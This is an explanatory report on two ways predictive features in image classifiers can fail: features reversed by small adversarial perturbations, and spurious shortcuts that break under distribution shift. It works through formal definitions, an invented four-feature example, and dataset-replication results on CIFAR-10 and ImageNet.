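# Non-robust features and spurious shortcuts: two ways a predictive feature can fail

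## What are non-robust features, and what are shortcuts?

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "cow". It learns from labelled examples and comes to depend on whatever patterns in the images predict the labels. Some of these patterns predict well on ordinary test images but fail under other conditions. Non-robust features are predictive patterns that a tiny, deliberate change to the image can reverse. Shortcuts are rules, such as "grass means cow", that stop working when the images come from a different source. Nearly all research on both concerns image classification, with some work on text.

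The standard example of a tiny change uses a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that a standard PNG file cannot store the change. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

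The usual example of a shortcut is relying on grass to recognise cows. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass, and a classifier trained on such photographs can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which presents a dataset for measuring how well animal recognition carries over to unfamiliar places, collected from twenty camera traps (automatic cameras that each watch one fixed spot). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds the reverse error, in which a classifier may label a green hillside with no animal on it a "herd of grazing sheep". The beach photograph was not altered, whereas the panda image was altered using a calculation aimed at one particular classifier.

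### Training, testing and two kinds of change

Standard training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimise the average error on unaltered training examples. The result is called a standard model. To check that the model hasn't just memorised those examples, researchers usually test it on a random part of the data that they set aside. The same process produced and selected the training and test images, so both come from the same distribution, and the test set is called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

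Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives two formal examples. The proportions of the labels may change, so that cows become rarer, or the images with a given label may change, so that the cows now stand on sand. A shift is natural if it comes from collecting real images differently. Corruptions are computer-generated degradations such as noise, blur or fog, which the tester chooses without reference to the model.

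An attacker changes one image at a time, and the perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually contains every change whose size, measured by a norm, is below some limit ε. The max norm is the largest change to any one number in the image, while the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, using a change from the perturbation set, so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial accuracy is the model's accuracy when every test input receives the worst allowed change that the attack can find.

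Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the n numbers in an image. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every number by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No single number changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with n. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so an ε of 0.007 raises the sum by 840m. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its expected contribution to the sum is zero. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but the attacker can use its gradient to find which way to shift each number to increase the error.

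The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs perturbed during training to raise its error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and their network's error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions use stronger attacks, which take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

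### Features that a small change can reverse

The weighted sum explains how small changes add up, but not what the weights respond to or whether that is anything real. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that much of the vulnerability comes from the data. On their account, ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes to an image can reverse, and standard training gives a model no reason to avoid them.

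Their definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, for instance a score for how furry an image looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that its units make no difference. A feature is then "ρ-useful" if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the given distribution. If +1 means dog and −1 means cat, a furriness score that tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats will tend to have a positive product with the label for both animals. ρ (rho) is a lower bound on how strongly the score and the label are correlated. A score with the opposite signs is equally useful because we can multiply it by −1.

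The feature is "γ-robustly useful" if it also satisfies

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Here Δ(x) is the perturbation set for the input x, δ (delta) is one change from that set, and "inf" is the lowest value that any change in the set can produce. The number γ (gamma) is the counterpart of ρ under attack. Because the lowest value is taken for each image before averaging, the attacker can choose a different change for every image.

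A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ of zero or more. The worst allowed changes push the average below zero, so the feature then points to the wrong class.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, 3y and 0.1y, where y is the label and both labels are equally common. After rescaling, each number gives a feature exactly equal to y, so each has the highest possible usefulness, 1. If an attacker can change either number by up to 0.5, the first feature moves by at most 0.5/3, or about 0.17, and its worst-case usefulness is 0.83. The second can move by as much as 5, so its worst-case usefulness is −4. The two features are identical on unperturbed data, but only the second is non-robust. This classification depends on the size of the perturbation set. With a limit of 0.05, the second feature would keep a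 usefulness of 0.5, and with a limit of 4, even the first feature's would turn negative.

Standard training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so a standard model will use both numbers. Adversarial training instead minimizes the highest error that any allowed change to each example can cause, so a feature like the second one does more harm than good. Ilyas and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing changes of up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Their standard model had an accuracy of 95.25% on unperturbed test images and 0.0% on adversarially perturbed ones. An adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 90.83% on unperturbed images and 70.90% on perturbed ones.

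The formulas are permissive, however. Suppose a two-class model is right on 95% of ordinary images and wrong on every attacked one, and f is the model's own answer, +1 or −1. The usefulness of f is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and it falls to −1 under attack. By definition, f is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, whatever causes the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues concede a related gap, which they credit to Gabriel Goh. The definition also admits a mixture of a useful feature that survives the attack and a useless one that does not. The stronger claim that the part of the image the attacker alters is itself predictive has to be tested by experiment.

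### The test with relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard model on the original images. For each training image, they then picked a new target class and ran an attack of 100 small steps, which changed the image slightly until the model classified it as the target. They labelled the changed image as the target class, so a picture of a dog might look almost the same but be labelled "cat". Finally, they used standard training to train a new model on these relabelled images and tested it on the original test set with its correct labels.

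They chose the targets at random in one version, and in the other they gave every image of a class the label of the next class in the list. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
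| Perturbed and relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the relabelled pictures would learn nothing useful from the version with random labels, and would learn the wrong names from the version relabelled by a fixed rule. The models must therefore have learned to classify correctly from what the perturbations added to the images.

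The fixed-target version scores lower but is the better evidence. With random targets, visible features such as the dog's shape start out unrelated to the new label, but the attack can shift them slightly towards it. A new model could learn from this shift, so part of the 63.3% may come from features that do survive small changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call this "robust feature leakage" and give it as a main reason for building the fixed-target set. In that set, the dog's shape is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a model that relied on it would get the test images wrong. Ilyas and colleagues found that the fixed-target model matched 43.7% of the true labels and only 16.2% of the shifted labels, which a model relying on visible shape would have predicted.

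The basic result has also held in other experiments. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), five network architectures trained on relabelled adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 reached between 74% and 79% on the ordinary test set. When the same perturbed images kept their original labels, the networks reached 6% to 11%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target version to five collections of medical images and finds useful non-robust features there too. To a trained radiologist, the training scans would look unchanged but wrongly labelled.

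The meaning of this result is less settled. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation for the same outcome. In this account, natural images lie on a thin sheet within the far larger space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes stays close to that sheet, dipping just under the images of one class and just over those of the other. An attack pushes an image off the sheet and across the boundary. The relabelled images then form a slightly warped sheet of their own, and a new model that learns to separate them also classifies the original images correctly. The perturbation therefore need not add any feature of the new class. The formal definition does not distinguish between the two accounts, because the first model's output satisfies it under both.

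Not every adversarial example involves a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Engstrom and colleagues had already accepted that such examples exist and said they never meant to rule them out. Low adversarial accuracy is therefore a sign that a model may depend on non-robust features, but an imperfect measure of how much.

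The test images behind the table were i.i.d. with Ilyas and colleagues' original photographs, meaning they came from the same distribution. The accuracies therefore show that patterns that can be reversed by a small change predict the label on that distribution, but not whether they would still predict it if the distribution shifted.

### Rules that work until the data change

The idea of a shortcut begins with distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by classifying decision rules, where a decision rule is any way of getting from an input to a label. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

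The widest level of the classification contains all possible rules, including useless ones. For example, the rule "answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. The next level contains only the rules that work on the training pictures. Some of these overfit, as a memorised list of those pictures would, and fail on new pictures of the same kind.

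The third level contains the rules that also succeed on an i.i.d. test set. In the toy problem, at least three rules do so, classifying objects by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) or by location. These rules can't be distinguished with an i.i.d. test, because location and size go with the label there just as they did in training. Distinguishing them requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, which differs systematically from the training data. The fourth and narrowest level contains the intended solution, here the rule based on shape, which also works on the o.o.d. tests. A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth.

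Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on the toy problem. It easily classified new pictures like the ones it was trained on, but its accuracy fell to random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, so it had learned to classify them by location. This depended partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

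The real cases they collect have the same structure. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. On one text dataset, the language model BERT could pick the correct line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

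A rule counts as a shortcut only relative to an intention and to a shift. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the star and moon pictures don't show that shape was the intended cue. The choice of shift matters as much, because a test set with random object sizes would expose the rule that counts white pixels but not the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts in words, but for a single feature the definition can be written in the notation of Ilyas and colleagues: E[ y · f(x) ] is clearly positive on the training distribution and falls to zero or below on the shifted one. The formula contains no perturbation δ because no one alters the images to exploit the model.

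### Spurious and core features

Researchers also describe the features that shortcuts rely on as spurious. In statistics, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect a causal link. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both follow the moon, but changing the tide would not brighten the sky. Machine-learning researchers can seldom establish causes in a collection of photographs, so in practice they often use the meaning of the label to decide which correlations are spurious.

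*Salient ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes core features from spurious ones. Core features are part of the object's definition, as limbs are for "dog". Spurious features often appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the flowers that often accompany a vase. In the follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), online workers judged five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They labeled 4,370 class-feature pairs as core and 630 as spurious. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. The workers judged from images and heatmaps, so the method can only sort patterns that people can see.

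Spurious features can predict the label very well on i.i.d. data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves for its setting that learning them can improve performance on data from the training distribution. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label even though the two are associated in the data. This definition makes sense only if "predictive" refers to what the label means rather than to statistical association.

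Exceptions in the training data limit how accurate a model can be if it relies only on such a feature. If 2% of the training cows are not on grass, a rule based on grass misclassifies those cows, and only they push the model towards a different rule. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* calls such examples "bias-conflicting" and studies the case in which the core features predict the training labels perfectly and the spurious ones almost do. Even then, standard training often produces a model that relies on the spurious features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats it as well known that deep networks tend to rely on an image's background or on the presence of certain words.

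Whether a feature is spurious doesn't determine whether it is stable, meaning that its correlation with the label persists under a given shift in the data. Grass is spurious for "cow" everywhere, but it is still stable if the new photographs come from another country where cows also graze in meadows.

The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions above suggest. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and one of the existing definitions it lists equates shortcuts with adversarially brittle features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a prevailing view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses "non-robust" both for spurious attributes and for the features that adversarial perturbations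 exploit. Whether one kind includes the other depends on the definitions. The two used here differ in what they vary, which is the input within a small set for Ilyas and colleagues and the distribution for Geirhos and colleagues. From here on, this report uses "non-robust feature" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and whenever it uses the word "robust", it states what the model or feature is robust to, such as an ℓ2 change of 0.5, blur or a new set of cameras.

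## Can a feature be one without being the other?

A feature can have either flaw without the other. A feature that small changes to the input can reverse may still predict the label in data from other sources, and one that no small change can reverse may stop predicting it there. An invented example with four features, one for each combination of flaws present or absent, can prove this.

### Four invented features

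Suppose half of all photographs show a cow, labeled +1, and the other half show a camel, labeled −1. A program reduces each photograph to four numbers, and an attacker may change each number by at most 0.2.

- Shape is +1 if the animal's outline looks like a cow's and −1 if it looks like a camel's. It matches the label in 90% of photographs, wherever they come from.
- Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. It matches the label in 95% of the training photographs.
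- A fine pattern, too faint for a person to notice, is +0.1 or −0.1. Its sign matches the label in 95% of photographs, wherever they come from.
- A faint scanner mark is also +0.1 or −0.1. One office scanned most of the training cows and another scanned most of the camels, so the sign of the mark matches the label in 95% of the training photographs.

Now suppose the new photographs come from zoos, where either animal may stand on grass or sand and staff use whichever scanner is free. After this shift, the background and the scanner mark match the label only half the time.

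The table gives each feature's usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it. The number in brackets is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sign of that feature alone as its prediction.

| Feature | In training | Under attack | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.8 (90%) | 0.6 (90%) | 0.8 (90%) |
| Background | 0.9 (95%) | 0.7 (95%) | 0 (50%) |
| Fine pattern | 0.9 (95%) | −1.1 (0%) | 0.9 (95%) |
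| Scanner mark | 0.9 (95%) | −1.1 (0%) | 0 (50%) |

Shape already has a variance of one, so it needs no rescaling. Its product with the label is +1 for 90% of the photographs and −1 for the other 10%, so the average is 0.8. The attacker can lower every product by 0.2, which reduces the average to 0.6. No answer changes, because a shift of 0.2 can't push +1 below zero. The fine pattern must be multiplied by 10 to reach a variance of one, which also increases the attacker's shift from 0.2 to 2. Its usefulness falls from 0.9 to −1.1, and its accuracy falls to zero because the attacker can turn every +0.1 into −0.1.

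The four features therefore fill all four cells of a two-by-two classification:

| | Still predicts after the shift | Stops predicting after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Survives the attack | Shape | Background |
| Reversed by the attack | Fine pattern | Scanner mark |

Researchers often make a feature non-robust in synthetic data by making it faint. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives features meant to survive an attack an amplitude of 6.0 and the others 0.2. It also uses more faint features than strong ones, following earlier work that found faint features to be denser. The invented example has only two faint features, and each predicts well by itself. In real images, many faint features that each predict only weakly could have the same effect.

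### The attack ranks the shortcut first

Of the four features, the background is the most useful under attack, at 0.7, and shape is second, at 0.6. Someone who picked a single feature by this measure would pick the background, which is the shortcut.

The same thing happens when a classifier can combine features. If each feature errs independently of the others for a given label, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution takes a majority vote among the background, the fine pattern and the scanner mark. Shape is too weak to overturn a two-to-one vote. This classifier is right 99.3% of the time in training and 72.5% of the time after the shift. Under attack it is never right, because the attacker can make two of the three votes wrong in every photograph.

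The classifier with the best adversarial accuracy, by contrast, uses only the background. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that a classifier can avoid all errors under attack only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's limit. Here 2ε is 0.4, but the two values of the fine pattern are only 0.2 apart, as are those of the scanner mark. The attacker can therefore set both numbers to zero in every photograph, which leaves the classifier with shape and background. When these disagree, the background is right about twice as often as shape, so following the background gives the best possible adversarial accuracy, 95%. After the shift, that classifier does no better than chance.

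This order depends on the numbers in the example. If the background matched the label in only 85% of the training photographs, its usefulness under attack would be 0.5 and shape would come first. The example proves that a classifier can have high adversarial accuracy while relying completely on a shortcut, but not that this usually happens. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports evidence that adversarial training increases real image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds.

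### An attack is a distribution shift of limited size

The two properties are independent, but there is an exact mathematical link between attacks and shifts. Adversarial risk is the average loss when every input receives the worst change the attacker may make. It is also the ordinary average loss on the worst distribution that lies close enough to the original one:

E over (x, y) from D [ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(x′, y) ] = max over D′ in B(D, ε) of E over (x, y) from D′ [ ℓ(x, y) ].

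Here D is the original distribution and ℓ is the loss, which may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. B(D, ε) contains every distribution we can reach from D by moving each input at most ε without changing its label. This set is called a ball of radius ε in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distances measure how far we have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The ∞ version counts only the longest move, so moving 1% of the photographs a given distance counts as much as moving all of them that far.

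Each example in any distribution in the ball comes from moving an original example by at most ε, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss within ε of that original. The distribution's average loss is therefore at most the adversarial risk. Moving every original example to the point within ε where its loss is highest gives a distribution in the ball whose average loss equals the adversarial risk, so the equation holds.

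Most of Pydi and Jog's proof deals with a technical problem that this sketch skips. For some classifiers, the set of inputs that an attacker can push into error is so irregular that standard probability theory cannot assign it a probability, which leaves the left side of the equation without a clear meaning. Pydi and Jog give conditions that rule this out. In Euclidean space, which includes images as lists of numbers, the loss only has to be Lebesgue measurable, a condition that any practical classifier meets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that prepare for the worst distribution in a given set, includes a version of the same result and uses it to connect these methods to adversarial training.

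The move to the zoos changes the background by more than the attacker could. The scanner mark matches the label in 95% of the training photographs and 50% of the zoo photographs, so matching the zoos would mean flipping the mark in 45% of the training photographs. Each flip is a move of 0.2, so a shift that changed only the scanner mark would lie just inside the ball. We would also have to flip the background in 45% of the photographs, but each of those flips is a move of 2, ten times the attacker's limit.

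*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) turns the equation into a guarantee against an attacker who slightly alters training images, leaving the labels correct, so that the resulting model does badly on unaltered images. The paper proves that if the altered distribution is within ε of the original, a model's error on the original data is at most its adversarial error on the altered data. The same inequality holds for any other shift within ε, deliberate or not.

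In the example, the classifier that follows the background has an adversarial error of 5%, so its error is at most 5% after any change in scanners alone. This bound doesn't cover a change of background, which raises the error to 50%. The bound can also be well above the actual error. A classifier that uses only the scanner mark has an adversarial error of 100%, but its error after the shift is 50%.

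Real photographs show the same difference in size. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and Ilyas and colleagues limited the attacker to an ℓ2 change of 0.5. Suppose replacing grass with sand changes half of those numbers by 0.3 each. The ℓ2 size of that change is 0.3 × √1,536, or about 11.8, which is more than twenty times the limit. Low adversarial risk at a limit of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee anything about an image that has changed this much.

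### Both labels depend on which changes we consider

Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features relative to "some specified set of valid perturbations", and the definition doesn't require the perturbations to be small. Suppose we let the attacker change the background by up to 2, because a cow on sand is still a cow, and keep the limit of 0.2 for the other numbers. The background's usefulness under attack drops from 0.7 to −1.1, which makes it a non-robust feature even though neither the photographs nor the feature has changed. Shape then ranks first under attack, and the classifier with the best adversarial accuracy follows shape, which is right 90% of the time in every column of the table.

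Raising the limit for all four numbers together would not have this effect. With a common limit of ε, the usefulness under attack is 0.9 − ε for the background and 0.8 − ε for shape, so the background stays ahead for any ε. The new perturbation set works only because whoever chose it already knew that the background is irrelevant to the label.

Tao and colleagues tested this on MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both halves predict the label. Standard models rely entirely on the digit, which is easier to learn, so their accuracy falls to random guessing when the digits are random. An earlier attempt to fix this with adversarial training failed. It had let every pixel value in the image change by up to 0.3. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit's pixel values change by up to 1 and kept the photograph fixed. The results below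 are for VGG-16, a standard image network.

| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial, whole image may change by 0.3 | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, only the digit may change, by up to 1 | 91.3% | 91.2% |

With the uniform limit of 0.3, the digit, like the background in the invented example, stayed predictive under the attack but not after the shift. With the redrawn perturbation set, the digit became non-robust, and adversarial training removed the model's reliance on it. This training also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images by about nine points.

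Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the shift. If the new photographs came from other farms and deserts instead of zoos, the background would keep its 95% accuracy, and a rule based on it would not be a shortcut. The fine pattern, which still works on the zoo photographs, would fail if someone compressed the new photographs heavily enough to erase faint detail. Even shape could fail, for instance if the animals were lying down.

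People choose which attacker and which shift to consider. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this for attacks, writing that features are non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity". The two-by-two table therefore classifies features only for a given attacker and a given shift.

### Real candidates for the four cells

Backgrounds are the most secure real example of any cell. Geirhos and colleagues collect several cases of classifiers failing when the background changes, and no one can turn a meadow into a beach by changing each pixel imperceptibly. The metal token that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia study belongs in the same cell, since it is plainly visible on the scan. A small change to an image doesn't affect how much grass a person sees, but it may affect a standard network's internal measure of grass, because an attacker can target that measure like any other output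 of the network. The classification is therefore secure for the background itself and for models that measure it reliably. Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained models rely on backgrounds suggests that such models exist. They also note that the spurious features they study may differ from the imperceptible ones that other researchers blame for adversarial vulnerability, as the background differs from the scanner mark.

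An object's shape is the natural candidate for a feature that passes both tests, but the evidence doesn't single it out. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues started from randomly chosen photographs and adjusted each one until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained model matched those of a given training image. They gave the adjusted photograph that image's label and then used standard training on the new set. The resulting model correctly classified 48.27% of the ordinary test images under attack, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. When they used a standard model to guide the adjustment, the new model had almost no accuracy under attack. The images therefore contain useful features that survive small changes. But the procedure keeps whatever the adversarially trained model uses, which could be the background as well as the shape. Shape isn't always stable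 either, since an object's outline changes with the viewpoint. Whether texture passes both tests is disputed.

The best candidate for features that small changes reverse but that still predict in new photographs comes from the relabelled images that Ilyas and colleagues made. They tested the models trained on these images on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected to imitate the original CIFAR-10 test set. The random-target model's accuracy fell from 63.3% on the original to 55% on the new set. The fixed-target model, which gives the better evidence, scored 43.7% on the original and 44% on the new set. Both models scored higher on CIFAR-10.1 than we would expect from their original scores and the trend among ordinary models.

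This classification is tentative. Ilyas and colleagues ran the test to check for overfitting to a much-used test set, and CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift because its makers were trying to reproduce that test set. The result also reflects everything a model learned from the perturbations, so some individual patterns may have failed while others made up for them. Such features do worse on other shifts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* states that a feature's weakness to attack "does not necessarily imply" weakness to other shifts, then tests this on corrupted medical images. Models that had learned only from non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance.

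*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. It reports that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers become largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from images without human labels, and calls them "paradigm-wise shortcuts". This suggests that the features' usefulness depends on the kind of training. It doesn't show that they stop predicting the label in new photographs, because the experiment, unlike CIFAR-10.1, changes how the model learns and not where the images come from.

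The only well-established counterpart to the scanner mark comes from synthetic data. Tao and colleagues made one random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class and added it faintly to every training image of that class, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. A network with standard training then scored 10.12% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.62% after training on unaltered images. The lower score is no better than random guessing, because the network had learned almost nothing except the patterns. An attacker with the same limit could erase such a pattern, and one with twice the limit could replace it with another class's pattern. Adversarial training on the altered images raised accuracy on unaltered test images to 84.57%.

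Natural versions plausibly exist, such as sensor noise that differs between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues list almost invisible high-frequency patterns among the subtle shortcuts that networks can use. But to place a natural pattern in this cell, someone would have to show both that a small change reverses it and that its correlation with the label fails in data from another source.

Comparing models on ordinary test images can't replace the second measurement. *Natural Jammers* sorts the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by whether a standard network and an adversarially trained one classify them correctly. It calls the 10% that only the standard network gets right "Spurious". Removing fine detail from these images cuts the standard network's accuracy on them from 100% to 23.7%, so its answers depend on such detail. But the sorting uses no photographs from a new source, so it can't distinguish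 a fine pattern from a scanner mark. In the invented example, about 4.5% of the training photographs would fall into this set. In these photographs, the fine pattern and the scanner mark are both right, but the background, the only feature the other classifier uses, is wrong.

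## Do models that use non-robust features do worse on newly collected photographs?

Standard models use non-robust features, and they lose accuracy on newly collected photographs. Adversarially trained models use these features less, but on the closest reproductions of the original test sets, they lose about as much accuracy as standard models that were equally accurate on the original test images. On some other collections, such as neighbouring video frames, they do better than their accuracy on the original images predicts. Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers built by 2021.

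The comparison is indirect, because researchers can't remove a model's reliance on non-robust features without changing anything else. Adversarial training weakens that reliance, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy, by more than four points when Ilyas and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. It may also increase reliance on backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues report. And it probably leaves some non-robust features in use, since an attack still lowered the accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained model by about twenty points. Any of these differences could explain why an adversarially trained model does better or worse on new photographs.

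A more direct test is to train a model only on relabelled adversarial images and then measure its accuracy on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10.1, but their result is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary models do on the same photographs.

### Rebuilding two test sets

By 2019, researchers had been testing their models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years, so the high scores might have reflected tuning to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

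CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matches CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers who built it took the role of the original student labellers.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidate images for a class and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original test images. For each class, Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of the originals' selection frequencies and drew ten new images to match it. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2.

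Every model lost accuracy on the new images, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
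| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The models kept almost the same order, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than one, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because if years of tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a form of tuning that produces the same drop in every model. They concluded that the new images probably come from a slightly different distribution, despite their efforts to match the old one.

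They also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which fell almost exactly on the line. It therefore lost about as much accuracy as we would expect from a standard model with the same starting accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 formula predicts that the two models of Ilyas and colleagues, with original accuracies of 95.25% and 90.83%, would lose 7 and 10 points on the new photographs. Comparing only these raw drops would make the adversarially trained model seem more affected by them, although the formula predicts the same drop for any model with its accuracy.

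### Harder images explain much of the ImageNet drop

Accuracy dropped by 11.8 points on the main version of the new ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues made two other versions from the same pool of photographs. One used only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and accuracy was on average 3.2 points below that on the original test set. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, and accuracy was 2.1 points above the original. The labels were correct in all three versions, so accuracy depends heavily on how readily people recognise the images.

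It is therefore critical to match selection frequencies accurately, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image. Flickr's search results contain many unclear images, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most of theirs. If seven or eight out of ten workers select a Flickr candidate, that score is therefore more likely to overstate how often people in general would select it than the same score for an ImageNet image.

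Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. If we flip each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads every time, the kept coins match the first pile's record, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips. In a simplified model of the image selection, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr pool. With ten workers and Engstrom and colleagues' example distributions, the unfiltered pool makes up 29% of the mixture.

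Engstrom and colleagues then had forty new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new images were therefore harder to recognise than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the old data with only five workers per image, which makes the estimates noisier. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

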